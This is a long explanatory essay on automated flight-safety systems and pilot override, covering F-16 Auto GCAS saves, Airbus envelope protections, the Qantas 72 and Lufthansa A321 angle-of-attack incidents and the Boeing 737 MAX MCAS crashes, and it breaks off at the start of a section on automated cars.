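The best-known case is the student's dive on 5 May 2016. He was training in Arizona with an allied air force, under the call sign Ocho, and passed out in a turn of more than 8 G. He told Thuloweit that his vision usually narrows gradually under high G, but that this time he had no warning. The jet fell from 17,000 feet with its engine at full power while his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, shouted "recover" over the radio. Ocho woke to the shouting, was confused for about a second, saw the ground and pulled up. The system had already started the recovery. O'Sullivan could not tell whether the student or the software had saved the aircraft until they watched the cockpit video.

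Two similar cases occurred over Nevada in 2020. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports that the system stepped in at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one and 4,000 feet in the other, compared with 3,500 feet in the worked example. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center judged that they would have acted too late on their own. The article also lists eight G-LOC events across several types of aircraft in the 2020 fiscal year. The system activated in only these two, which suggests that many pilots who pass out wake up while they are still high enough to recover.

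JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch, speaking at a defence technology event in Tel Aviv, put the total saved at no fewer than 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. There are more pilots than aircraft because some F-16s have two seats. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which may be an older count. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, a different type of fighter.

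Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system, and the manufacturer has an interest in a high number. The judgement is not difficult when flight data show a jet seconds from the ground and the pilot had been unconscious. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives over the remaining service life of its F-16s, and it had passed that figure by 2021. The count has the same weakness that Mapes found in the old accident data, because it leaves out the flying hours and false activations needed to calculate how often the system saves a pilot or activates falsely.

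### Crashes it could not prevent

Auto GCAS depends on the aircraft's power, sensors and computers. An F-16 that crashed in South Korea in 2023 had an electrical fault 11 seconds after takeoff. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that several systems failed in less than 30 seconds, including Auto GCAS and the navigation unit that shows the pilot where the horizon is. The fault therefore made the pilot more likely to become disoriented and disabled the system meant to protect a disoriented pilot. Investigators could not establish what caused the fault.

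After a Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS disappeared off the island's east coast in January 2026, lawmakers pressed the air force to install the system faster. But Auto GCAS might not have prevented the crash. *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (Taipei Times, 2026) reports that the air force said a computer failure could have caused it, and a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS cannot act if the mission computer that feeds it has failed. The stronger evidence for installing the system in Taiwan is two earlier crashes, in 2020 and 2022, which NOWnews attributes to G-LOC. Taiwan's older jets have analogue flight controls, which made the upgrade slow and expensive, and the air force expects to finish it in 2028.

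The Thunderbird crash is harder to classify. The accident board found that G-induced loss of consciousness caused it and named two contributing factors, both physiological, so its findings are not evidence of a fault in the collision avoidance system.

### Whether pilots trust it

Pilots can switch the system off, so it protects only those who are willing to leave it on. Lyons and colleagues surveyed and then interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots cared most that the system did not give false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the display marks that let them anticipate a recovery, and the recovery itself, which resembled the one they had learned in training.

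The views of fifteen test pilots are weak evidence of what squadron pilots think, because the test pilots had repeatedly watched the system work, while most squadron pilots will probably never need it. One of the researchers, Mark Skoog, had also co-written the developers' engineering paper with Whitcomb.

The researchers then studied operational pilots. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* describes plans for a large survey and for visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on the first year, using semi-structured interviews with F-16 pilots. In a separate online survey of 142 operational pilots, trust was related to the pilots' own characteristics, what they had learned about the system and the situations they flew in.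 By 2018 the research programme had sampled about 500 F-16 pilots. A one-time survey cannot establish whether good experiences produce trust or whether pilots who already trust the system remember their experiences more favourably.

Onnasch and colleagues associated heavy automation with loss of skill, but that is less of a concern here because the pilot still does all the ordinary flying. Lyons and colleagues worry more about too much trust. A pilot who believes the system will always step in may fly more aggressively, and the marks on the display show how much room is left before it does. High trust scores could therefore be a good or a bad sign. Flight recordings would be a better test than questionnaires, because they would show whether pilots pulled out of dives later once they had the system.

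## Airbus flight limits: protections the pilot cannot exceed

Auto GCAS intervenes in an F-16 only when a crash is seconds away, and even then the pilot can override it. On Airbus airliners, the flight-control computers enforce limits throughout ordinary flight, and even an alert, skilled pilot who is sure of being right cannot exceed them by pulling harder on the control. These limits are called hard protections, as distinct from soft protections, which resist the pilot's input but can be overridden with enough force.

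### What the computers limit

In older airliners, cables and rods connect the pilot's controls to the machinery that moves the elevators, ailerons and rudder. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which calculate how far to move each surface. Because every command passes through the computers, they can be programmed to carry out only part of it.

Airbus introduced digital fly-by-wire on the A320 in 1988 and used it to keep the aircraft inside its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it stays controllable and structurally safe. The most important of these is the angle of attack, the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. Raising it increases lift up to a point, beyond which the airflow breaks up, lift drops sharply and the wing stalls. Small vanes on the fuselage turn with the airflow to measure this angle.

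The table gives the A320's limits in normal law, the mode in which the computers work when they have no serious faults.

| Quantity | Limit | Danger it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | just short of the stall; varies with speed and flap setting | stalling |
| Bank | 67°, or 45° while the angle-of-attack protection is active | rolling over |
| Pitch | 30° nose up (25° with full flaps, and less at low speed), 15° nose down | climbing or diving too steeply |
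| Load factor | +2.5 G to −1 G with flaps retracted, +2 G to 0 with them out | overstressing the structure |
| Speed | a little above the normal maximum | loss of control and structural damage |

The pitch and load figures are from *A320 Protections*, a forum post by AF330 (2015) that appears to quote the pilots' manual. The bank figures are from *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, FlyByWire Simulations' guide for flight simulator users. The bank and load limits are consistent, since a level turn at 67° of bank needs just over 2.5 G.

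If a pilot pulls the stick fully back in fast flight, the aircraft pulls 2.5 G and no more. In slow flight, the angle of attack reaches its limit first. Above a threshold that Airbus calls AlphaProt, the position of the stick sets the angle of attack directly. If the pilot lets go, the angle returns to AlphaProt. If the pilot pulls all the way back, it rises to AlphaMax, the highest angle the computers allow, which is just below the angle at which the aircraft would stall. The automatic throttle also applies full power if the angle gets high enough.

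The protections require working sensors and computers. After certain combinations of faults, the system drops to alternate law, which has fewer protections, or to direct law, which has none and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the pilot's stick input.

### The case for each approach

Airbus argues that a hard limit lets crews use the aircraft's full performance. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside has to pull hard enough to clear it without stalling the wing, and has a second or two to judge how hard that is. In a note on flight tests of its low-speed protections, Airbus (2023) tells crews in this situation to rely on the protection and pull fully back "without any limitation". A companion note from Airbus (2023) gives the same advice for avoiding other aircraft at high altitude, where the limit allows only a mild shaking of the wings.

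Boeing's 777 is also fly-by-wire, but its protections are soft. If the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, and if the aircraft gets too slow, the control column becomes heavy to hold. A pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can still go past the limit. Boeing believes the pilot should have final authority because designers cannot foresee every emergency. For example, a crew about to hit a mountain might well accept damage to the wings to avoid it.

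Certification rules leave some room for that choice. They require an airliner's structure to withstand 1.5 times its limit load without failing, so a wing designed for 2.5 G should survive 3.75 G for a few seconds. But a wing can't produce 2.5 G at every speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the aircraft has to fly at about 1.6 times its stalling speed to reach 2.5 G. Below that speed, a pilot who pulls past the angle-of-attack limit loses lift. Boeing's extra freedom is therefore useful mainly in fast flight, while Airbus's limit helps most in slow flight near the ground, where airliners are more often at risk of hitting terrain.

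Boeing's soft protections have another advantage, which is harder to quantify. If one acts on false data and becomes a hazard, the pilot can override it directly.

### What accident figures can and cannot decide

According to Airbus (2023), accidents from loss of control in flight have fallen by 89% on the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. Envelope protection very probably contributed, but newer aircraft also have better displays, engines and warning systems, and their pilots have had better training. The figure is even weaker evidence for comparing hard limits with soft ones, because Airbus includes the 777 and 787, which have soft limits, among the aircraft with envelope protection.

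Successful interventions seldom get much attention. In July 2012 an Air France A321 approaching Paris lost speed without the crew noticing, and its angle-of-attack protection came on. The report by the French investigation agency BEA, *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection*, records no injuries or damage. The protection may have prevented an accident, but a heavy control column might also have alerted the crew in time.

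A contributor to the forum thread *Ask The Pilot* argues that the 2013 Asiana crash at San Francisco, in which a 777 got too slow and hit a sea wall, would have been difficult to reproduce in an Airbus. That may be right, but part of the reason is that an Airbus adds power automatically when the angle of attack gets too high, and a manufacturer could combine that feature with soft limits.

Fatal accidents are also too rare for a fair comparison of hard and soft limits by counting crashes. In an invented example, hard limits might lead to one fatal crash in every 50 million flights and soft limits to two. After 50 million flights with each, the expected difference would be one crash, which could easily be due to chance. Experiments with cars can compare hard and soft protections directly, but investigations of airliners are better at showing how a particular protection goes wrong.

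### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. At 12:40 local time, one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending false readings. These units supply the flight-control computers with data on the air and the aircraft's motion. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew got both stall and overspeed warnings, which call for opposite responses. Captain Kevin Sullivan flew by hand using the other instruments, which were steady.

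Two minutes later the nose dropped without warning to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The aircraft lost 150 feet in about two seconds and 690 feet in all before it began to climb. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes after the first. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts undone.

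The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the dives to a gap in the software that filtered the angle-of-attack readings. Each of the three units had its own vane. For most measurements, the computers used the middle of three values to exclude a single bad reading. They could not safely do this with angle of attack, because vanes 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the nose. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, making the middle value wrong too. The computers therefore averaged vanes 1 and 2 and used all three to check for errors.

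If vane 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers ignored current readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. This dealt with nearly every kind of error.

| False readings from one unit | Response of the filter | Effect on the flight controls |
|---|---|---|
| one brief spike | uses the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then returns to normal | none |
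| a jump that lasts | uses the last good value, then switches to the other two units | none |
| a steady drift | follows the drift until it is large enough to detect, then drops the unit | brief and minor |
| two brief spikes, the second present 1.2 seconds after the first began | accepts the second spike as genuine | nose-down command |

The last row shows what happened. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the software accepted the next readings without comparing them. Unit 1 was giving 50.6 degrees and unit 2 was giving the true value, about 2.3 degrees. Their average was about 26 degrees, far above the stall angle. The stall protection then moved the elevators by 4 degrees to push the nose down, and a separate correction for a tendency to pitch up at high speed added another 6. A larger error would have done less harm, because an average above 30 degrees would have dropped the system to alternate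 law and removed the stall protection's 4 degrees.

Sullivan pulled back at once, but the plane did not respond. "I was basically a passenger at that point," he told AIN (2017). His stick was working, but it only sent requests to the same computers, which gave the false stall priority over his input for about 1.8 seconds. A feature meant to smooth out sudden changes made this worse because it lowered the false value gradually after the spike had ended. In the second dive, the stick had no influence for about 2.8 seconds.

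A soft protection might have reduced the injuries but probably would not have prevented them. Even a fast pilot needs time to notice a dive and oppose it, and people were hitting the ceiling within two seconds. A hard pull at the wrong moment could also have thrown them back down more violently. The ATSB praised Sullivan for not overcorrecting, a restraint he attributes to his Navy training. He said in Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* (2025) that nothing in his airline training had helped him that day.

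### How rare was it?

The filter had been in service since 1992, and in more than 28 million flight hours this was the only dive it was known to have caused. The ATSB classified the effect as hazardous rather than catastrophic. Near the ground the protection was less sensitive, and in simulations of a false activation just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the crew did nothing. The guidance allows at most one hazardous failure in 10 million flight hours, and the ATSB concluded that one in 28 million was acceptable.

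One recorded event is too few to show whether the design met its target. At the usual 95% confidence limit, the true rate could be as high as about one in 6 million hours, which would be too frequent.

How the gap arose is perhaps more worrying than its frequency. Airbus redesigned the filter after flight tests exposed a problem in an earlier version, and the redesign introduced the new fault. Reviews, safety analysis and simulations all missed it, largely because nobody had expected a unit to produce repeated spikes. Investigators never found what triggered the spikes, though the unit had probably labelled the value of one measurement as another. Airbus then rewrote the filter. According to the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011), bad data from any one unit can no longer affect it.

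### A Lufthansa A321 with two frozen vanes

Protection against one bad unit does not help if two are wrong in the same way. On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board took off from Bilbao in the rain. During the climb, two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze in position at about 4.5 degrees. That angle was normal at the time, so no alarm sounded.

It became a false warning because the limits depend on speed. As an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, its wing stalls at a smaller angle, so the computers lower AlphaProt and AlphaMax. By the time the A321 neared 31,000 feet, AlphaProt had fallen to 4.2 degrees, 0.3 below the frozen reading. The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display, disconnected the autopilot and briefly lowered the nose. With the autopilot off, the stall protection took effect at once.

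Normally the protection lowers the nose until the angle of attack falls to AlphaProt. Here the measured angle could not fall, so the computers kept lowering the nose. The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute. About a minute into the descent, the computers rejected the third vane, which was working properly, because its readings differed from those of the two frozen ones.

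About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from Germany's accident investigators, shows that the aircraft then levelled off at about 27,000 feet. The pull worked because it commanded AlphaMax, which had been 5.8 degrees when the trouble began. As long as AlphaMax stayed above the frozen reading of 4.5 degrees, a full pull commanded a higher angle and the nose came up. At a higher speed, AlphaMax could have fallen below 4.5 degrees. A full pull would then have commanded a lower angle than the computers were measuring, and the nose would have kept dropping.

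The captain had stopped the descent, but he had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level, and the autopilot would not engage. The crew searched their handbook and found no procedure that fitted. They reset two computers, which made no difference, and exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's engineers on the ground. At the engineers' suggestion, they switched off air data unit 3, the only one receiving a correct angle of attack, and then switched it back on when nothing changed.

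Seven minutes after the descent began, the aircraft had automatically sent engineers on the ground the readings from all three vanes, which pilots do not normally see. At 8:52, about 40 minutes later, the engineers wrote that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. They first suggested switching off units 1 and 2, then said that unit 2 alone might be enough. The crew switched off unit 2 at 8:59. The computers had already rejected unit 3, so only one unit was left. This made the computers drop to alternate law, which switched off the stall protection. The captain could then release the stick, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed at its destination 50 minutes later.

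### The regulators' response

On 8 December 2014 Airbus sent operators a new procedure for this fault, in which crews switch off two of the three air data units if the protection comes on falsely. The next day EASA made the procedure mandatory through an emergency directive, which applied to the whole A320 family from 11 December (EASA, 2014). A similar directive covered the A330 and A340, and the US regulator adopted the same measures. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) quotes EASA's description of the worst case, a nose-down movement that "cannot be stopped with backward sidestick inputs, even in the full aft position".

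Regulators had known about this danger for two years. In 2012, EASA issued emergency directives about blocked vanes, first for the A330 and A340 and then for the A320 family (EASA, 2012). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2014) also warned that a full pull on the stick might not be enough. The 2012 directives concerned a particular design of plate around the vanes, and Airbus later told A330 and A340 operators how to refit the older design. The authorities had treated the problem as a fault in one part, although anything that froze two vanes together could cause it. This may explain why the Lufthansa crew had no suitable procedure. After the Lufthansa flight, the vanes' manufacturer examined all three with the BFU present and found no damage or contamination that would explain the blockage.

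### Overriding a protection by cutting off its data

Three sensors protect against a single failure only if they tend to fail separately. If each vane froze on one flight in 100,000, independently of the others, two would freeze together on about three flights in 10 billion. The real figure is likely to be far higher because the vanes have the same design and fly through the same rain and cold. When Airbus developed the A330 and A340, it judged a simultaneous failure of two air data units extremely improbable.

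Frozen vanes, which made the stall protection act without cause over Spain, had earlier kept the same protection from working on an A320. In November 2008, seven weeks after Qantas 72, a crew took the A320 on a test flight near Perpignan in France. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and water had got into the vanes. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the water froze in two of them soon after the aircraft reached 32,000 feet. When the crew later slowed down at low altitude to test the stall protection, it did not stop the aircraft from stalling because the frozen vanes showed a safe angle. Albright, a pilot who analyses accidents, notes that the stall was not survivable.

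Comparing the vanes' readings with a source that fails differently would help more than adding vanes of the same kind, which would not solve the problem. One such source is an angle of attack estimated from the aircraft's pitch and flight path. The ATSB mentions a check of this sort among the features that could have prevented the Qantas dives.

Until the computers can detect every such error, crews depend on an indirect override. They cannot overrule the protection, but they can switch off the units that supply its data, which puts the system in a mode without that protection. The switches are within easy reach on the overhead panel. The override's effectiveness has depended mostly on whether the crew knew which switches to use.

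| Flight | What pointed the crew to the right unit | Time until they switched off its air data |
|---|---|---|
| Qantas A330, September 2006 | an intermittent fault light | 30 minutes |
| Qantas 72, October 2008 | nothing | not before either dive |
| Qantas A330, December 2008 | a new procedure from Airbus | 28 seconds |
| Lufthansa A321, November 2014 | messages from engineers | 55 minutes |

The three Qantas flights had the same kind of fault. The December 2008 crew had the same switches as Sullivan, but they also had a procedure that Airbus wrote because of his flight, and they used it before the aircraft could dive. The ATSB thought it unreasonable to expect Sullivan's crew to find the answer in two minutes, because no message connected the faulty unit to the flight controls.

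Airbus told Flight Safety Australia that it is committed to ensuring that the crew ultimately has control. In the Lufthansa case, the crew did regain control after 55 minutes, with help from the ground. In the Qantas case, the dives ended because the false values stopped, and the second dive left the aircraft in alternate law without anyone choosing it.

Airbus could provide a more direct override by adding a single guarded switch that turns the protections off. A crew with a false stall warning could then use it without working out which unit had caused the warning. But a frightened crew in a real stall might use the switch too and lose the protection when they needed it. A switch would also have been too slow to help on Qantas 72, and the crews in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes had cut-out switches that did not save them.

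## The Boeing 737 MAX: an override that existed but failed in practice

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept lowering the nose because of a false angle-of-attack reading. The pilots had several ways to stop it, including a switch under the thumb, and both crews used at least one of them.

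### What MCAS was for

Pilots of a 737 raise or lower its nose with two surfaces on the tail. As SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* explains, the control column moves the elevators, while trim commands move the stabiliser, the larger surface to which the elevators attach. Pilots trim the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser until the column needs no force. If the stabiliser is badly out of position, they have to keep pulling or pushing the column.

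The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found that the engines and their housings pushed the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS, which moved the stabiliser to bring the nose down. It originally intended MCAS for fairly fast flight, then extended it to lower speeds.

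MCAS operated only with the autopilot off, the flaps fully retracted and the angle of attack above a threshold. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare them. Each command moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second for up to nine or ten seconds, up to about 2.5 degrees in total. When the angle of attack fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.

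If a pilot used the trim switches and the angle of attack still read high, MCAS waited five seconds and issued another command. When a sensor was stuck at a high reading, correcting the trim therefore led to another command.

### The overrides on paper

| Control | What it did against MCAS | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Electric trim switches on each control wheel | stopped or reversed a command | MCAS could start again after five seconds |
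| Two cutout switches between the pilots | disconnected the stabiliser's motor | also disabled the pilots' electric trim |
| Manual trim wheel | moved the stabiliser by hand | slow, and very heavy at high speed |
| Control column | opposed the stabiliser with the elevators | did not stop MCAS |

On earlier 737s, a firm pull on the column also interrupted nose-down electric trim. This was the most natural override, because a pilot who feels the nose drop pulls back before working out why. Boeing disabled it for MCAS because the system had to work while a pilot was pulling the aircraft towards a stall. That made sense for a real stall, but it removed the only override that pilots could use without first diagnosing the problem. It was also an unusual choice for Boeing, which prefers protections that pilots can override.

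### Lion Air 610

The Lion Air aircraft had a faulty replacement sensor, according to the *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators. The sensor read about 20 degrees too high on the aircraft's last two flights, but the first crew kept control. Their stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. After MCAS had acted several times, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose down, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew flew on to their destination, trimming the aircraft with the manual wheel.

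The captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. KNKT found that the written defect entry was incomplete and that nobody fixed the fault.

The next crew took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route, northeast of Jakarta Indonesia, 2018* reports that the stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway. Four seconds after takeoff, the first officer called out that the two airspeed displays disagreed. He later asked a controller for the aircraft's altitude and speed because the crew could not tell which instruments were correct.

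MCAS issued its first command once the flaps were up, and the crew countered it with opposite trim. They then extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS. They probably did not know why the commands had stopped, because Boeing had not told pilots that the system existed. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS issued more than 20 commands in six minutes.

The captain countered these commands with his trim switches more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, according to *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (Anchorage Daily News, 2019). Malaysiakini reports that he did not brief his colleague properly. Neither pilot used the cutout switches. The first officer did not fully counter the last few commands, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

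The captain's trimming overrode the system every time, but he had to keep doing it. He may not have realised how much it mattered, in which case he could hardly have explained that at the handover.

### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. The stick shaker activated, the displays conflicted, and the crew engaged the autopilot on the third attempt. It disconnected after 32 seconds, while the flaps were still retracting, and MCAS activated four seconds later.

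The timings below are from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). The stabiliser scale runs from 0 at the nose-down end to 17, and one unit is about one degree.

| Time after the first command began | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | first command ends | 2.1 units, down from 4.6 |
| 14 seconds | captain trims nose up for about two seconds | 2.3 |
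| 22 seconds | second command; captain interrupts it and trims up for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| 38 seconds | crew move the switches to cutout | 2.3 |
| 43 seconds | third command has no effect | 2.3 |
| 1 minute 49 seconds | first officer tries the manual wheel and soon gives up | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes 11 seconds | switches are on again; two very short trim inputs | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes 21 seconds | fourth command lasts about five seconds | 1.0 |
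| 3 minutes 44 seconds | recording ends | |

This crew knew about the cutout switches. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered an addition to the flight manual telling pilots with a false angle-of-attack reading to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. The first officer suggested this 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, and the switches stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser, as intended.

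But the stabiliser was still far too nose-down. The captain had needed nine seconds of trimming to undo about seven seconds of MCAS, because the pilots' switches moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. At that rate, he would have needed about 11 more seconds to return it to 4.6 units, where it was when the trouble began. By using the cutout first, the crew lost the use of the motor that could have done this. For the next two and a half minutes they pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds.

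The manual wheel was meant for this situation. It moves the stabiliser mechanically, so the pilot has to overcome the air load by hand. That load grows with the square of speed. The crew had selected 238 knots for the climb, but the engines were still at takeoff power, and the aircraft passed its 340-knot limit before the first officer tried the wheel. At 340 knots the air pressure on the tail is about twice what it is at 238.

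*Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a forum copy of part of the investigators' interim report, describes tests of the trim wheel on a ground rig. With the stabiliser 1.5 units out of trim at a simulated 340 knots, the wheel was impossible to turn with one hand. Turning it with two hands was difficult and took 30 to 40 pounds of force. The accident aircraft was 2.5 units out of trim, which the rig could not reproduce, and its pilots also needed their hands for the control column.

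About 30 seconds before the crash, the crew restored the cutout switches to normal, tried the autopilot again and made two brief trim inputs. They may have wanted to use the electric trim motor, but restoring its power also let MCAS use it. MCAS acted five seconds after their last input. The nose dropped from slightly above the horizon to 7.8 degrees below it in 3.5 seconds, and the crew could not pull it up again. All 157 people on board died.

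### The three-second assumption

Before the aircraft entered service, Boeing's safety assessment rated the hazard of a false MCAS activation as major, two grades below catastrophic. According to findings from the Indonesian investigation listed by AirInsight, Boeing chose this rating because it assumed that a crew would respond correctly within three seconds, that the column alone could control each MCAS input, and that the crew would then trim away the remaining force. The cutout switches were available, but Boeing did not consider them necessary.

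The longer a pilot takes to react, the more force the pilot has to overcome. MCAS moves the stabiliser by about 0.8 degrees in three seconds and by about 2.5 degrees in a full command. The Ethiopian captain pulled on the column throughout the first command, roughly as Boeing expected, but he trimmed late, 14 seconds after the command began, and his brief input was too small.

FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions, and Boeing tested them in a simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and the pilots felt the heavy column, saw the trim wheel turning and watched the nose drop. The NTSB objected that Boeing had tested the movement without simulating the sensor failure that could cause it. A false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts, which divide the crew's attention and call for different checklists.

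The reasoning behind the rating has a serious flaw. MCAS could rely on one sensor because the crew served as the backup, but the failure of that sensor made the crew less able to do that job. A safety analysis that treats sensor failure and crew failure as independent will badly underestimate the risk. The NTSB noted that on all three flights with the fault, including the one that landed safely, the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions.

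The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and aviation authorities of several countries, criticised how the certification work was organised. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals properly, and that Boeing employees who did certification work on the regulator's behalf faced "undue pressures". Reuters reported the panel's conclusion that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it gave the FAA. That would help explain how Boeing could extend MCAS to lower speeds without anyone re-examining its reliance on a single sensor.

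### How much was the crews' and airlines' fault?

Some defenders of the aircraft argued that well-trained pilots would have survived. The best evidence for this is that another Lion Air crew landed safely with the same fault. Indonesian investigators also criticised the first officer on the flight that crashed, who had done poorly in training and struggled to find a checklist. They included the airline's handling of the defect among nine contributing factors, though Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, says their report treats Boeing as the catalyst.

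The French agency BEA makes a more detailed case about the Ethiopian flight in comments on its page about the crash, *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*. It says the crew should have followed the stall and unreliable-airspeed procedures before MCAS acted. Both procedures would have had them switch off the automatic throttle. Instead, the engines stayed at takeoff power, and the resulting speed made the column and the wheel harder to move. BEA also says the captain trimmed too little. Pilots who repeated the event in a simulator found it instinctive to trim until the column force went away.

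The first officer had only 361 flying hours, and BEA thinks events overwhelmed him from the start. It also criticises the airline for sending out information about MCAS through an electronic document system without checking that pilots had understood it. The Ethiopian report gives only one probable cause, which concerns MCAS, although BEA and the NTSB had both asked for more analysis of the crew's performance. BEA says tests suggest that something hit the sensor, most likely a bird, while the Ethiopian report stresses earlier electrical and flight-control faults that a bird could not have caused.

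BEA's criticisms are convincing, and the Ethiopian report is weaker for leaving them out. But they don't justify Boeing's assumption, because certification has to allow for the crews that airlines employ. If crews handled this failure correctly 99 times in 100, the chance of losing at least two of the first three flights to experience it would be about 3 in 10,000. The real success rate must have been much lower, unless many other crews handled the fault without anybody noticing. BEA agrees with the Ethiopian report about MCAS's part in the accident.

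### The redesign

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020. FAA (2021) lists the use of a single sensor and the repeated commands after a reset as the first two safety issues that it reviewed. Boeing describes three changes to the software:

- MCAS operates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree.
- It activates only once in response to a false reading.
- Its total authority stays within what a pilot can overcome with the column.

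Two sensors are enough here, although comparing them cannot reveal which one is wrong. MCAS can stay inactive when they disagree, since the pilot can fly the aircraft without it. Two sensors that failed in the same way could still mislead MCAS, as two frozen vanes misled the automation on the Lufthansa A321. The other two changes limit what MCAS can do even if its data are wrong, so they protect against that case. The third also restores much of what Boeing had taken away from the column. Pulling the column does not switch MCAS off, but it is always enough to keep control.

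Boeing also changed the manuals and training, which was worthwhile but would have been a poor substitute for the software changes. The Ethiopian crew crashed even though they had received new instructions and used the right switches.

### Four conditions for an effective override

The definition of an effective override already requires that the operator recognize the need to intervene and have time to do so. These flights show that a system should be called overridable only if its operator is also strong enough to work the control and knows which control to use and how.

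| Condition | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | crew felt the nose-down trim but did not identify a runaway stabiliser | crew identified the trim problem within about 35 seconds |
| Time | enough for each command, but the next soon followed | enough to use the cutout, but the speed was already building up |
| Strength | enough while the captain kept trimming | not enough to turn the wheel or hold the nose up at the end |
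| Knowledge | crew had never heard of MCAS | crew knew about the cutout, but did not trim fully before using it |

An override works only if all four conditions hold at once. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the override would work only about 66% of the time. In practice, the conditions affect one another. BEA thinks the effort of pulling on the column left the Ethiopian pilots with less capacity to think, so a lack of strength probably made recognition harder too.

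An engineer can measure strength with a force gauge and ask pilots what they know. It is harder to test whether a crew will recognise a failure and have time to respond, because a test pilot who expects a runaway stabiliser will spot it much sooner than a crew who expect a routine flight. A fair trial would put ordinary airline crews in a simulator without warning them, then simulate the sensor failure with all its alerts. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA develop better methods for checking assumptions about how pilots will respond, and then require manufacturers to use them.

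## Cars whose driver does not respond

Boeing assumed that airline pilots would respond to a failure within three seconds. Makers of automated cars must also assume how quickly a person will take over, but an ordinary driver has no simulator training and may be watching a film or asleep. Cars have a big advantage over aircraft because they can stop. When nobody takes over, an automated vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach a safer state, usually a standstill. But stopping in a motorway lane may not be very safe, and the driver may respond partway through the manoeuvre and want to take back control.

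### Who acts when something fails

The usual ranking of automated cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. The ranking depends on who steers, who controls the speed, who watches the road and who handles the fallback, meaning the response when the automation fails or meets conditions outside its design limits, such as snow or the end of a motorway.

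| Level | Who drives | Who acts when something fails | If the user asks to take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | driver | driver | the driver is already driving |
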